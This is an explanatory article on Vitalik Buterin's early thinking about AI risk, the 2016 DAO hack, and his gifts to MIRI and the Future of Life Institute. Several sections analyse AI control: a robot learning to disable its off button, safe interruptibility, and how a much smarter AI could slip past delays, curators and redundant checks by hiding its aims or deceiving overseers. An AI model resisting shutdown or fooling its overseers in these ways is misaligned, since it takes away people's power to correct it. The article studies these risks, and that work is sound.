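# Vitalik Buterin on AI risk before 2023, and his gifts to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

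## Buterin's first contact with the rationalist community, 2014 to 2015

Vitalik Buterin is a Russian-Canadian programmer who invented Ethereum, a blockchain on which people can run programs as well as send money. He has given more than $5 million in ether, Ethereum's currency, to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organization in Berkeley that works on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI. Since November 2023 he has also argued for speeding up technologies that defend people and do not concentrate power, a programme he calls d/acc. He got to know the people who first worried about AI at about the time Ethereum began, long before he proposed d/acc.

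### Ethereum and its autonomous organizations

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers share and update by fixed rules. Bitcoin's ledger records how many coins each person holds, and its rules cover little besides moving those coins. During 2013 Buterin worked with several projects that tried to add other uses to Bitcoin, and he often found the work frustrating. In *Ethereum* (2014), a post on the new project's blog, he recalled drafting his alternative in San Francisco in November 2013. Ethereum would have its own programming language, so that anyone could put a program on the blockchain, give it money, and have it pay the money out under conditions set in its code.

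The most ambitious use he had in mind was the decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO. In *DAOs, DACs, DAs and More* (2014), Buterin tried to define the term. He wrote that any organization combines some property with rules for how its members may use it. If the rules run as code on a blockchain and the members make the decisions, the result is a decentralized organization. A DAO instead makes decisions for itself in some way, and pays humans to do what it cannot. He distinguished the two by whether a majority of members should be able to band together to steer the organization, which he considered normal in a decentralized organization but a bug in a DAO.

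In the same post, Buterin contrasted a DAO, which has "automation at the center, humans at the edges", with an AI, which would need no people at all. He outlined a series of steps toward an AI, starting with a program that runs a business on a rented server and spends the profits on more servers. A better version could rent from any provider on the web, and a still better one could upgrade its own software. After that it would enter new industries, and the last step is a full AI. Buterin treated all this as a hard engineering problem. The danger he dwelt on was that a dishonest hosting company might cheat the program.

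### MIRI, LessWrong and the Skynet question

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. In 2009 he started LessWrong, a website that hosted the Sequences, his long series of essays on reasoning and AI. The rationalist community is made up of the readers who gathered there and around the blogs of the economist Robin Hanson and of Scott Alexander. Alexander would have a lasting influence on Buterin.

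Yudkowsky worried that a machine able to rewrite its own code might quickly become a superintelligence, far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task, and that its goals might not include human welfare. He called such a machine unfriendly AI. It could do harm without malice. In 2003 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips. It would turn people into paperclips along with everything else, because they consist of usable atoms. AI researchers had reached no consensus that such rapid self-improvement was possible when the journalist Sam Frank visited MIRI's office for *Come With Us If You Want to Live*, published in Harper's Magazine in 2015. MIRI was also small, with yearly revenue that had first passed $1 million in 2012.

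Frank's article covers both circles. It begins at an Ethereum meetup in Manhattan in February 2014, where a young man asked how much "Skynet risk" there was, referring to the military network in the *Terminator* films that tries to exterminate humanity. Jonathan Mohan, a volunteer, answered. He expected thousands of DAOs to start merging and buying each other for profit. He doubted that this would ever lead to Skynet, but proposed the line of code "If Skynet then exit" in case it did.

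Buterin had raised the subject himself a few weeks earlier. When he unveiled Ethereum in Miami in January 2014, he listed crop insurance, gambling, file storage and social networks as uses, and ended with "perhaps maybe even Skynet", according to the transcript in Early Days of Ethereum's *Vitalik Buterin reveals Ethereum at Bitcoin Miami 2014*. Some of the audience laughed. Hack Curio's *Decentralized Apps, Plus the Skynet Armageddon* leaves open whether he was joking, but Frank asked him at Harvard that March, and Buterin called Skynet "a fun joke". He may have meant his own line or the whole idea, but either way he did not sound worried. When asked for a photograph, he brought up Skynet again and put on mirrored sunglasses. By then he had read through the Sequences and, in October 2013, Yudkowsky's novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which he thought "a really good book".

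He had another chance to discuss AI risk in December 2014, when Frank interviewed him on stage in New York. The invitation advertised Frank's coming article on "unfriendly artificial intelligence". In the edited transcript, Triple Canopy's *Decentralized Autonomous Society*, Buterin talks about Bitcoin, online drug markets, social insurance and basic income, but not AI risk. He comes closest when he predicts that software will manage many small details of people's lives and will have to guess their preferences, because what people say they want is not always what they want. That gap is close to the centre of the problem Yudkowsky worked on, but Buterin mentioned it as a feature of a convenient future.

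### Futarchy and the appeal to LessWrong

Hanson's ideas appeared in Buterin's writing before Yudkowsky's did. Futarchy is Hanson's proposal that people should vote on a measure of success and let betting markets choose the policies. Buterin explained it in *An Introduction to Futarchy*, published in August 2014, with the example of a bank bailout. Suppose voters have chosen GDP in ten years as their measure. Two markets open, one for a bailout and one for no bailout. In each, people trade a token that will pay $1 for every trillion dollars of GDP. If the average price over two weeks is $24.94 in the bailout market and $26.20 in the other, traders expect GDP to be higher without the bailout. The government then does not bail out the banks, and the system cancels every trade in the bailout market.

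He worked through five objections to futarchy. The one he called the crux was that most policies have too small an effect on the price traders are betting on. A trader may be sure that a chief executive adds eight cents to a share price, but if the price could land anywhere within $2.50 of the forecast, betting on the eight cents alone is very hard. He concluded that futarchy suits large decisions better than small ones.

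Another objection to futarchy is that human values are complex and a single number captures them badly. Buterin wrote that if the measure were GDP per head, a policy that killed the 99.9% of people who are not super-rich would win. Yudkowsky had made the same complaint about AI goals, and Buterin used the vocabulary of Yudkowsky's essays, calling this the "fragility-of-value problem". Buterin did not think it was fatal, because in practice voters would correct the measure before anything so obvious happened. If they had to do so often, though, the system would slide back into ordinary democracy. He added that a DAO could use futarchy just for deciding who receives newly issued tokens, where the worst outcome is that somebody squanders them, but he called even this version "only an experiment".

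Buterin's firmest statement of the period came on 31 December in *On Silos* (2014), which lists several claims, "all of which I believe in". None of them concerns AI. One is that futarchy is promising enough to be worth trying. Another is that the cryptocurrency community's main academic deficit is in economics and philosophy, and that its members should reach out to LessWrong more. A LessWrong post misreported this as a call to cure ignorance of advanced computer science and game theory. Buterin had expressly said that advanced computer science was not the main deficit, and he had described game theory as a key part of analysing blockchain protocols without saying that the community lacked it.

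### "Superrationality and DAOs"

Three weeks later, on 23 January, he tried out some LessWrong philosophy himself in *Superrationality and DAOs* (2015). He presented its ideas much more tentatively than the list in "On Silos". He warned at the start that the post contained "crazy ideas", and that describing one did not mean he gave it even a 50% chance of being right.

Buterin asked why any organization would want to run on public code, where competitors can read its every plan. His answer starts from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would do better if both cooperated than if both defected. He used Yudkowsky's version, in which four billion people have a fatal disease that only substance S can cure. Producing S requires the help of an AI from another universe. The AI's only goal is to have more paperclips in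 its own universe, and it can make them out of S. The two sides will never meet again. Each has one chance to grab extra S for itself, but doing so destroys some of it.

| | Humans cooperate | Humans defect |
|---|---|---|
| AI cooperates | 2 billion lives saved, 2 paperclips | 3 billion lives saved, 0 paperclips |
| AI defects | 0 lives saved, 3 paperclips | 1 billion lives saved, 1 paperclip |

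Whatever the AI does, humans save a billion more lives by defecting. They save three billion instead of two billion if the AI cooperates, and one billion instead of none if it defects. So they should defect, which in this case also seems morally right, since no paperclip in another universe is worth a billion lives. The AI likewise gets more paperclips by defecting, whatever the humans do, so it defects too. The result is one billion lives saved and one paperclip, when both sides could have had two billion lives and two paperclips by cooperating.

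People often escape such traps by contract or law. Where they cannot, Buterin argued, they sometimes escape because they can read each other. He borrowed an argument from the economist David Friedman. An honest person just acts naturally, while someone who only pretends to be honest must work out what to do and also how an honest person would look while doing it. Most people are bad at this, so real honesty can pay better than the fake kind. In Buterin's phrase, humans are "leaky agents" who keep exposing parts of their source code. Two agents that can detect virtue in each other can then follow this strategy, which he took as the definition of a virtuous one:

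1. Try to determine whether the other party is virtuous.
2. If it is, cooperate.
3. If it is not, defect.

A virtuous agent will cooperate with another virtuous agent and defect against a cheat. Buterin called this the essence of superrationality, and concluded that a virtuous agent always does at least as well as a cheat.

That is strictly true only if the agents never misread each other. Suppose each misjudges the other independently with probability *e*, and the payoffs are those in the table, in billions of lives or in paperclips. Against a virtuous partner, a virtuous agent earns 2 − *e* on average and a cheat earns 1 + 2*e*, so virtue is the better strategy only while *e* is below one third. Against a cheat, a virtuous agent averages *e* less than another cheat would, because it sometimes cooperates by mistake and gets nothing. Buterin recognized this weakness, naming sociopaths, who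 can fake friendliness convincingly, as perhaps the main defect of the system among humans.

Buterin added that large companies are harder to read than people, because a marketing department can make the company seem friendly without knowing what the factory does. DAOs are much easier to read, since anyone can inspect the code that governs them. Outsiders can see whether a futarchy maximizes human lifespan or paperclips, and the two will behave very differently even if the same people run them. In principle, a DAO could carry out step one by reading another DAO's code. Buterin did not say how the check would end when each program's answer depends on the other's. He also thought that the DAOs likely to come first, such as gambling services and file storage, would be too simple for this, which would require DAOs that could make more or less arbitrary decisions by futarchy or some form of voting.

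Buterin acknowledged that public code shows the rules but not the people behind them. Fortune (2026) later reported that a small group of large token holders often decides DAO votes, and that founders and investors have lost enthusiasm for DAOs.

Buterin also conceded in the post that superrationality does not help with public goods, which benefit people whether or not they contribute. Superrationality works by shutting cheats out of a circle of trust, so it can help where one side knows more than the other, as in his example of a trader who makes $4 on each lemon she knows to be bad. In his public goods example, Bob could give $1,000 to Bitcoin development and bring $10 of benefit to each of 100,000 people. Bob would end up $990 poorer, and nobody can punish him by withholding the benefit, so he keeps his money.

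### The objection on LessWrong

somnicule (2015), in *LINK*, shared the post on LessWrong the next day. Another user, DanielVarga, doubted that Yudkowsky's circle would welcome the combination. An advanced DAO, he wrote, was a believable candidate for an uncontrolled seed AI, meaning an AI that could improve itself into something far more powerful. somnicule disagreed on two grounds. Blockchains are slow, and DAOs would make decisions by the same means as existing organizations, such as voting or prediction markets. Nobody expects their bank to become a seed AI.

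DanielVarga replied that a DAO could take advice from a fast computer elsewhere and use mathematical proofs to check it without redoing the work. He added that a DAO didn't have to stick to voting. It could also own, buy and build things, and it could be very intelligent but would not be human. He qualified this by saying that he was more optimistic about unfriendly AI than MIRI was, and was only saying that this path deserved some study.

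His reply refutes the point about speed. The comparison with a bank holds up better, because the intelligence in his scenario comes from the outside computer, so somebody must first build a very capable AI. The DAO adds money and a way to act without an owner. Under Buterin's definitions from the previous May, such a thing would be an AI and not a DAO, since it would no longer need people. But he also asked in that post whether genetic algorithms should rewrite a DAO's code, so the distinction was not firm. Buterin's username, vbuterin, does not appear in the thread.

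It does appear a few days later, under DanielVarga (2015), in *[LINK] The P + epsilon Attack*. That post discusses an attack Buterin had described, which targets systems that reward users for voting with the majority. In DanielVarga's version, each of 99 players earns 10 points for an honest vote if the attack fails. The attacker promises 11 points to everyone who votes dishonestly, payable only if the attack fails. Each player then has a reason to vote dishonestly, so the attack succeeds and the attacker pays nothing.

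One reader objected that a player who expected the others to split 49 to 49 would do better to vote honestly. Buterin answered that such an exact balance could not last in a real game with many players, so he preferred to assume that no single vote is ever decisive. He also assumed that all hostile parties collude, and called this a deliberate double standard. He confirmed to another reader that the superrational solution is for everyone to vote dishonestly with a probability just under one half. The honest side should then still win, and the attacker has to pay nearly half the players. Buterin had in mind attackers with money to spend, and he did not compare the problem they pose with that of AI until 2016.

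## The 2016 argument that blockchain design and AI safety share a problem

Buterin made that comparison during Ethereum's first major crisis. An attacker had found a way to drain The DAO, an investment fund that ran on code of the kind Buterin had described two years earlier. According to Nathan Schneider, the media scholar who edited Buterin's 2022 essay collection *Proof of Stake*, the fund had raised $150 million worth of ether, held about 15% of all ether, and had not yet begun investing.

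### The attack on The DAO

The DAO's code included a "split" function, which let investors move their share of the money into a new fund, called a child DAO. On 17 June 2016, while the attack was still going on, Buterin explained it in a notice titled *CRITICAL UPDATE Re*. The attacker called the split function, then called it again from inside itself before the first call had finished. By repeating this, the attacker collected ether many times in a single transaction.

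The attacker could not spend the ether yet because it sat in a child DAO whose rules blocked withdrawals for at least another 27 days or so. In his notice, Buterin announced a proposal for a "soft fork", a change to Ethereum's software that would make the network reject any transaction taking ether out of The DAO or its children. That would freeze the money without reversing any transactions. A "hard fork" would go further and change the ledger so that investors could get their ether back. Schneider writes that people argued over whether the code had to stand as written, glitches included, and that Buterin championed the hard fork.

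The DAO was a smart contract, a program that runs on Ethereum, and the network had run it exactly as written. Two days after the attack, Buterin argued in *Thinking About Smart Contract Security* (2016) that theft from a smart contract is, by definition, a difference between implementation and intent. If the programmers had intended the result, the same transfer would be a donation. But intent is complex, and he thought friendly-AI researchers had explained why better than anyone else. He had raised the same problem, the fragility of value, about futarchy in 2014, when he
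 argued that any attempt to write down all human values will miss some corner case.

### One problem in two fields

On 4 July he turned this into a general argument in *Why Cryptoeconomics and X-Risk Researchers Should Listen to Each Other More*, after early feedback from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Cryptoeconomics is the design of blockchain systems that use cryptography and economic incentives to make self-interested participants behave as intended. An X-risk, or existential risk, is a danger that could end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects.

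Buterin had noticed people from AI safety taking an interest in blockchains. Tallinn had proposed studying blockchains as a way to solve global coordination problems, and the cryptographer Ralph Merkle was interested in how DAOs could govern. Buterin argued that this interest reflected a shared problem, and was not just computer geeks moving from one geeky topic to another. Both fields, he said, were trying to regulate a very smart and complex system, whose behaviour is hard to predict, with "a very simple and dumb system" that is inflexible once created.

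In AI, his simple system is a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes. The AI tries to maximize the score. An AI told to cure cancer might find that the most reliable way is to kill everyone first. If its designers rule that out, it might permanently freeze all humans instead. In the more detailed version he had given in the June post, the AI gets 99.99% of the way to a cure through molecular biology before discovering that human extinction would take it to 100%.

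In blockchains, the simple system is the code. A fixed algorithm has to reward validators, the participants who check transactions and agree on their order, so that they keep building one consistent history even though they can make any deals with each other. The DAO had the same difficulty on a smaller scale, since its developers intended one use for the split function and the attacker found another. Merkle's plan for a democracy run as a DAO needs something very like an AI's utility function. Its metric for success must go up with social progress and down with existential risk, and it must be easy enough to measure that measuring it does not become a political battle.

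Buterin described AI safety as agents with an IQ of 150 trying to control agents with an IQ of 6,000, and cryptoeconomics as agents with an IQ of 5 trying to control agents with an IQ of 150. He accepted that these are different problems but thought the similarities were "not to be scoffed at".

The best case for Buterin's argument is that blockchains provide evidence AI safety researchers could not get in 2016, because they had no superintelligence to test their ideas on. Blockchain developers had live systems holding real money, and anyone in the world could profit by finding a case the developers had missed. Buterin called the result "a live experiment" from which everyone could learn.

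### Power to stop but not to seize

Buterin's first remedy was to give a DAO a group of curators with limited powers. The curators could rescue it from an attack, for instance by freezing a payment, but could not take the money themselves or cause more than moderate disruption. He compared this to research on "safe AI interruptibility".

That research had just produced *Safely Interruptible Agents*, a paper by Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong, who worked at Oxford and with MIRI. The paper describes a hypothetical robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse or fetch more from outside, which earns a bigger reward. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human shuts the robot down and carries it in. The robot may learn from this that going outside isn't worthwhile, and stay indoors. A robot could likewise learn to disable its off button.

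Their solution is to temporarily force the agent to behave differently and make sure it does not learn from the interruption. Whether this works depends on how the agent learns. Q-learning, a standard method, judges an action by assuming that the agent will do the best thing available next, even if a human forces it to do something else. Sarsa, a related method, uses whatever the agent actually does next, so interruptions distort its estimates unless the designers modify the method. Too many interruptions might also stop the agent from exploring, so its probability of obeying the button has to start below one and rise towards one as it learns.

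Curators and off buttons both give an overseer a limited power to intervene, but the limits solve different problems. Buterin restricted the curators so they could not rob the DAO. Orseau and Armstrong wanted to stop the agent from resisting its overseer, which has no parallel with a thief, who has every reason to resist. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) described interruptibility as part of corrigibility, the property of an AI that helps its operators correct or replace it.

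Buterin also mentioned versions of futarchy that apply the same idea to voters. Betting markets would have enough power to block an attack by a colluding majority, and voting would decide everything else.

### Delays and proofs

Buterin called deliberate delay a "highly underappreciated" solution, and noted that the proposed rescue was possible only because The DAO's rules delayed every action. Delay can also protect people who disagree with a decision. In the June post, he praised MakerDAO, a project to build a currency with a stable value, for planning to delay each rule change long enough for unhappy token holders to sell.

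The rescue shows that a delay can give people time to fix a problem, but they also need a fix that works. On 28 June the Ethereum developer Felix Lange (2016) reported in *Security Alert* that the soft fork had a serious flaw. It let people run computations without paying the usual fee, which could slow the network and keep out legitimate transactions. Because the ether was still locked up, there was time to try the hard fork instead. Buterin (2016) announced in *Hard Fork Completed* that the hard fork had taken place on 20 July and moved about 12 million ether into a contract from which investors could recover their money. This was 33 days after the attack, about six days longer than the minimum he had given for the lock. Schneider writes that counter-hackers had also delayed the attacker.

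Formal verification uses one computer program to prove a claim about another. Buterin gave two examples that combine it with his other remedies. One could prove that a certain kind of action can never happen in less than seven days, or that a certain kind of action cannot happen for 48 hours if the curators vote to flip a switch. With either proof, users would not have to trust that the programmers had implemented the delay correctly. For AI, he suggested that proofs could rule out simple bugs in a reward function that make some unintended behaviour look extremely valuable.

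In the June post, Buterin explained why he did not think anyone could prove "honesty" in general. Suppose someone wants to prove that nobody can steal 10,000 ether from a DAO. A withdrawal of that size might be a theft, or the DAO might have approved it as payment for a valuable service. Even if the DAO approved it, somebody may have manipulated the vote, so the proof also needs a definition of manipulation. Buterin remarked that a full list of such conditions could be so long that the list itself might have a bug. A program can prove that a payment waits seven days because the claim mentions only time and payments, but fairness has no comparable definition.

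### The values handshake

Most of the remedies so far came from software engineering, but the "values handshake" came from a short story by Scott Alexander, which he later republished on Slate Star Codex as *The Demiurge's Older Brother* (2017). A newly built superintelligence calculates that it is almost certainly not the first in the universe, and that an older one could destroy it. It simulates the older one to negotiate with it, and learns that every superintelligence starts out with the same fear. They can all do better by promising to protect each other's values. Some pairs go further and both adopt the average of their two sets of goals.

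LessWrong's *Values handshakes* quotes a later version by Alexander in which one AI wants paperclips and another wants thumbtacks. If both agree that the first has a 60% chance of winning a war, they can merge into one AI that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. A commenter on the story, aphyer, objected that the merger depends on diminishing returns, because an AI that values every paperclip equally would prefer a 50.001% chance of a universe full of paperclips to a guaranteed half.

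The objection works against an equal split if war destroys nothing. In the later version, each AI's share matches its odds of winning, and war destroys resources. Suppose a war would destroy a tenth of all resources. An AI with a 60% chance of winning can expect 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%, of the original resources if it fights, and 60% if it merges. So even an AI with no diminishing returns should prefer the handshake, provided each side can trust the other to go through with it.

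Buterin thought DAOs could supply that trust. The goal of a futarchy DAO is a published measure of success, so two of them could each adopt the average of their measures, and each could check the other's code. He connected this to superrationality, and argued that a DAO might be a very effective way for an institution to commit itself to a rule. But the hard fork he supported shows that a rule on a blockchain is binding only as long as the people who run the blockchain leave it alone. Sixteen days after the essay, about 85% of miners, whose computers then maintained Ethereum's ledger, were running the version that overrode the result of The DAO's code.

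### Separate teams

Buterin's "biggest lesson" from blockchains was to have different teams build the same piece independently, so that one team's oversight is unlikely to get past the others. Ethereum already did this. When he announced the hard fork, he reported that three separate versions of Ethereum's software, written in Go, Java and Rust, had followed the fork successfully.

Redundancy did not prevent two failures in the same episode, because it catches mistakes that one team makes in implementing a plan but not mistakes in a plan that all the teams share. Every version of the software carried out the theft, because the flaw was in The DAO's own program, which each version was designed to run as written. The soft fork's flaw, as Lange reported, was in the main Ethereum software "and other clients", so separate teams had repeated it.

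### The reposts of 2021

In November 2021, Emerson Spartz (2021) reposted the essay under its original title, calling it important but little known. He offered $100 for any post that applied ideas from crypto to existential risk and got at least 25 upvotes. The repost received 56 points and three comments on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, and 47 points and nine comments on LessWrong. The EA Forum commenters were friendly and raised no objections. One suggested using blockchains to help fund public goods.

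A LessWrong reader questioned whether AI safety needs a simple, inflexible controller. The reader argued that utility functions do not have to be fixed unless people decide to hard-code one and make it very difficult to change. Another reader replied that the simple system in Buterin's thesis is humanity, which is simple compared with a superintelligence.

The reply fits the IQ comparison but not the rest of the thesis, since people can change their minds and their plans. Buterin used two different controllers without distinguishing them. In the cancer example the controller is a fixed formula, and in the IQ comparison it is the people who write the formula. The objection is strong, because research on corrigibility aims to keep an AI open to correction so that its first goals need not be perfect. But it does not entirely defeat the comparison between blockchain design and AI safety, because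 designers who want to correct an AI later must still get it to accept correction before it becomes too powerful to stop.

Other readers discussed whether cryptocurrency could itself increase the danger. One pointed out that it lets AI systems take part in the economy without human intermediaries. The reply was that any programming interface does this, although cryptocurrency might make such trades harder to block. In a third comment, a reader explained that a program has to get past identity checks and tests meant to keep bots out before it can open a bank account. With cryptocurrency, a smart enough script could earn money, trade and even hire people without using the traditional financial system. The same reader was unsure how much this mattered for existential risk, because an AI that could keep improving itself might take over the banks just as easily.

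That doubt applies to the most powerful AI systems. A weaker one, able to run a business but not to break into a bank, would gain much more from money that needs no identity check. In 2014 Buterin had imagined such a program, which would rent servers and spend its profits on more of them, but he did not discuss this risk in the 2016 essay. Readers also thought that crypto's experiments with voting and with funding public goods might help if reducing AI risk requires people to coordinate.

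Buterin and Schneider included the essay in *Proof of Stake* in 2022. Flashbots' *From Asimov's Laws to Ethereum's Protocol*, a post about combining crypto with AI alignment, opens by quoting the essay.

### Against a much smarter opponent

Neither Buterin nor the commenters asked which of his remedies would still work against an opponent far smarter than their designers, so one has to infer the answer from how each remedy works. The IQ comparison leaves out the people watching the DAO. Its code may have had an IQ of 5, but these people were about as clever as the attacker, understood what had gone wrong and repaired the damage. If an AI had an IQ of 6,000, nobody that intelligent would be available to rescue humanity.

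This difference weakens delays and curators most. Both depend on somebody recognizing an attack in time, and a much smarter opponent could choose actions that look harmless until the waiting period ends. It could also deceive the curators or persuade them to help. Interruptibility is less vulnerable in one respect, because it removes the motive to resist. Orseau and Armstrong proved that even an ideal agent, one that learns to behave optimally in every deterministic computable environment, can be made safely interruptible. But they assumed its designers had given it a correct reward function, and a human still has to know when to press the button.

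Redundancy gets weaker as the opponent searches more widely. If three teams each have an independent 10% chance of missing any given flaw, all three will miss it only one time in a thousand. But if there are a thousand possible flaws, the chance that at least one gets past all three teams is about 63%, and a sufficiently capable opponent will find it. That chance is higher if the teams tend to make the same mistakes.

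A values handshake would offer people little protection. Its terms depend on each side's strength, so humans facing a far stronger AI could expect only a small share. They would also have to understand the AI's code well enough to know it would keep its side of the bargain.

Formal proofs are the most robust safeguard, since no amount of intelligence can make a correct proof false, but they protect only what they cover. For example, a proof that a payment must wait seven days does not stop an AI from reaching its goal another way.

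In his notice on the day of the attack, Buterin also advised developers to avoid putting more than about $10 million into most contracts until the community had more experience and better tools. This precaution does not depend on outwitting anybody. The equivalent for AI would be to give a system no more power than people could safely lose control of. In the essay, he came closest to this idea in a passing mention of "slow and phased" launches for future DAOs.

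## The gifts to MIRI and the Future of Life Institute, 2017 to 2021

Seventeen months after the essay, Buterin gave MIRI one of the largest gifts in its history. He gave MIRI a much larger one on 12 May 2021, the day he announced that he had given away trillions of meme coins that strangers had sent him.

### What MIRI received

MIRI held a fundraiser in December 2017 to expand its research team and raised $2,504,625 from 358 donors. The largest donation, ether worth $763,970, came from Buterin near the end. It made up just over 30% of the total and was more than MIRI's basic target of $625,000, though MIRI would have passed its top target of $1.25 million without it. Cryptocurrency holders had done well that year, and 66% of the money came in cryptocurrency. Another cryptocurrency founder, Jed McCaleb, who created Ripple, had earlier given MIRI $500,000 worth of Ripple's currency, in about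 January 2014.

In 2021, Buterin gave MIRI 1,050 ETH, which MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* valued at $4,378,159, or about $4,170 per ether. MIRI called the gift a surprise. It was more than seven times what MIRI raised in its 2019 fundraiser.

| Date | Asset | Value | Rank among MIRI's gifts at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | Ether | $763,970 | Third |
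| Unknown, almost all before May 2021 | Unknown | About $269,000, perhaps including matching funds | Unknown |
| 12 May 2021 | 1,050 ETH | $4,378,159 | Third |
| Total | | $5,411,216 | |

The total comes from MIRI's *Top Contributors* list, last updated in April 2026, and the middle row is that total minus the two announced gifts. The list counts matching funds that a gift brought in, so some of the $269,000 may be other people's money. But MIRI wrote in May 2021 that Buterin had previously donated over $1 million. Unless that figure also included matching funds, he had given at least $236,000 on top of the 2017 gift.

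The dates of these smaller gifts are not public, but a table of donations from July 2018 helps narrow them down. The table, in *Playing around with sci-kit learn on donations data* (riceissa, 2018), lists $802,136 from Buterin to MIRI. Many other donors' totals match MIRI's list to the dollar, so this figure probably came from an earlier version of the list. If so, about $38,000 of the extra money had arrived by mid-2018, and most of the remaining $231,000 came between then and May 2021.

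MIRI's next fundraiser, at the end of 2018, can explain only part of that. According to MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019), cryptocurrency holders gave about 6% of the $951,817 raised, or roughly $57,000. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* covers MIRI's funding in detail, but the only gifts from Buterin it mentions are those from 2017 and 2021.

### Gifts that came from other people or went elsewhere

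Two other large gifts to MIRI are easy to mistake for Buterin's. One was $1.01 million in ether in May 2017. MIRI announced the other, 3,001 of MakerDAO's MKR governance tokens, in the same post as Buterin's 1,050 ETH. It sold the MKR for $15,592,829, but the terms of the gift limited its spending to $2.5 million a year until 2025. MIRI mentioned no such limit on Buterin's gift.

In its post, MIRI attributes both of these gifts to one anonymous cryptocurrency investor, but its *Transparency and Financials* lists one anonymous investor who gave in 2018 and 2021 and a different one who gave in 2017. Whichever is right, MIRI lists Buterin separately from the anonymous donors.

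The gifts MIRI credits to Buterin before May 2021 total at most about $1.03 million, so the lists of donations that say he gave it $2.4 million in 2017 cannot be right. The error probably comes from a gift to the SENS Research Foundation (2018), which works on diseases of aging and announced in February 2018 that Buterin had given it $2.4 million in ether. riceissa's table lists the same sum under SENS, along with $1 million to GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor people, and $93,469 to the Internet Archive. MIRI received about 19% of the total given to the four charities.

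### The Shiba Inu tokens

In 2021 the makers of Shiba Inu (SHIB), a cryptocurrency named after a dog breed, sent Buterin a huge number of tokens without asking him. Malwa (2026), in *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI*, reports that they wanted to advertise that he owned half the supply. Makers of similar coins did the same. During that spring's cryptocurrency boom, the value of the tokens rose above $1 billion on paper.

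A paper value is the number of tokens multiplied by the latest price. Buterin could not have sold all his tokens at that price, because there were far too few buyers and each large sale would push the price down. He also expected the boom to end at any moment. In Malwa's account of the rush to sell, Buterin phoned a relative in Canada, who read out a 78-digit number from a paper in his closet. He then had to add it to another 78-digit number from his backpack. The secret key that controls an Ethereum account is about that long, so he had presumably split the key in two for safety.

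He sold what he could for ether and gave away much of the rest as tokens. On 12 May he said he had transferred more than 50 trillion SHIB and other tokens to a Covid relief fund in India, now known as CryptoRelief. *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India’s COVID-19 crisis?* (McGregor, Lau and Mukherji, 2021) put their value at $1.2 billion, more than foreign governments had given. India was then going through a severe wave of infections.

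Buterin explained his haste in a 2024 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good. He thought the chance to help India would soon pass, and that the coins could lose 90% of their value the next day. He expected CryptoRelief to get at most $25 million for them, but it got $470 million. The fund spent over half of that on Covid and India's medical infrastructure. Another part went to Balvi, Buterin's own programme against airborne disease. He burned the tokens he had not given away, putting them permanently out of anyone's reach.

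### The Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014, works on existential risks from AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. It has close ties to MIRI. Jaan Tallinn, who commented on Buterin's 2016 essay, co-founded FLI and calls MIRI a key source of his views on AI risk.

According to Malwa, Buterin divided his remaining SHIB equally between CryptoRelief and FLI. FLI had shown him a plan that covered all the major existential risks as well as projects to promote peace and better public reasoning. *Vitalik Buterin* on Kris Yotam's wiki puts the gift at $665 million and dates it to May 2021. Buterin expected FLI to get between $10 million and $25 million for the tokens, but it got about $500 million.

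FLI named the Vitalik Buterin Fellowships in AI Existential Safety after him. They support doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, and DanielFilan announced them on the EA Forum. Of the work associated with his gift to FLI, the fellowships are the closest to what he had funded at MIRI. FLI later put more of its effort into political campaigning, which he criticized in 2026.

The main gifts of May 2021 were as follows, with the smaller ether gifts valued at the price MIRI used.

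| Recipient | Gift | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell, which recommends charities, mostly in global health | 13,292 ETH | $54 million |
| MIRI | 1,050 ETH | $4.4 million |
| Methuselah Foundation, which funds research on aging | 1,000 ETH | $4.2 million |
| Charter Cities Institute | 500 ETH | $2.1 million |
| CryptoRelief | SHIB and other tokens | $1.2 billion on paper, $470 million in cash |
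| FLI | SHIB | $665 million on paper, $500 million in cash |

The Methuselah figure comes from Fight Aging!'s *Vitalik Buterin Donates More than $2 Million to the Methuselah Foundation*. The dollar amount in that headline is based on a lower ether price. MIRI received about 7% of the ether in the table and less than 0.5% of the money the six gifts produced.

### Did the 1,050 ETH come from sold tokens?

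The money for MIRI probably came from the tokens, but nobody has shown that it did. The EA Forum post *How Effective Altruists Influenced Vitalik Buterin to donate $1 Billion in Crypto* describes the gifts to GiveWell, MIRI and the Charter Cities Institute as proceeds from the tokens. The timing fits, and so does Buterin's own account. PANews' *Vitalik clarified his relationship with the AI security organization FLI* (2026) reports him saying that he converted some tokens to ether and gave it to relatively "normal" institutions.

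But neither PANews nor Malwa names MIRI as one of those institutions, and MIRI's announcement doesn't mention the tokens. Buterin also had ether of his own, as the 2017 gift shows. Units of ether are interchangeable, so if he mixed the proceeds with his savings, there may be no fact about which MIRI received. His choice to give some of this ether to MIRI matters more than where it came from.

### Who influenced him

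Effective altruists try to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Some of them hoped they had prompted the gifts, which began on 12 May 2021. According to the same EA Forum post, Greg Colbourn noticed Buterin's tokens between 7 and 10 May and suggested in a Facebook group that they ask him to cash out about a billion dollars for effective altruist causes. Luke Cockerham warned that a public tweet would alert the market to a huge seller. Another member tried to reach Buterin through his father, who was noncommittal.

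The post's title states the influence as fact, though its author had no connection to anyone involved. Colbourn was more careful, writing "I'm not sure if we can claim credit" but adding that they might well have had some influence. A commenter on the post shared this doubt and pointed to the 80,000 Hours interview.

The interview gives little support to the claim. Buterin attributed the timing to the emergency in India and the likely crash, and credited Sandeep Nailwal, who led CryptoRelief, with a large part in making that gift happen. He didn't mention the Facebook group. A message could still have reached him and affected when he gave or how much went to GiveWell. It is much less likely to explain the gift to MIRI, which he had supported since at least 2017.

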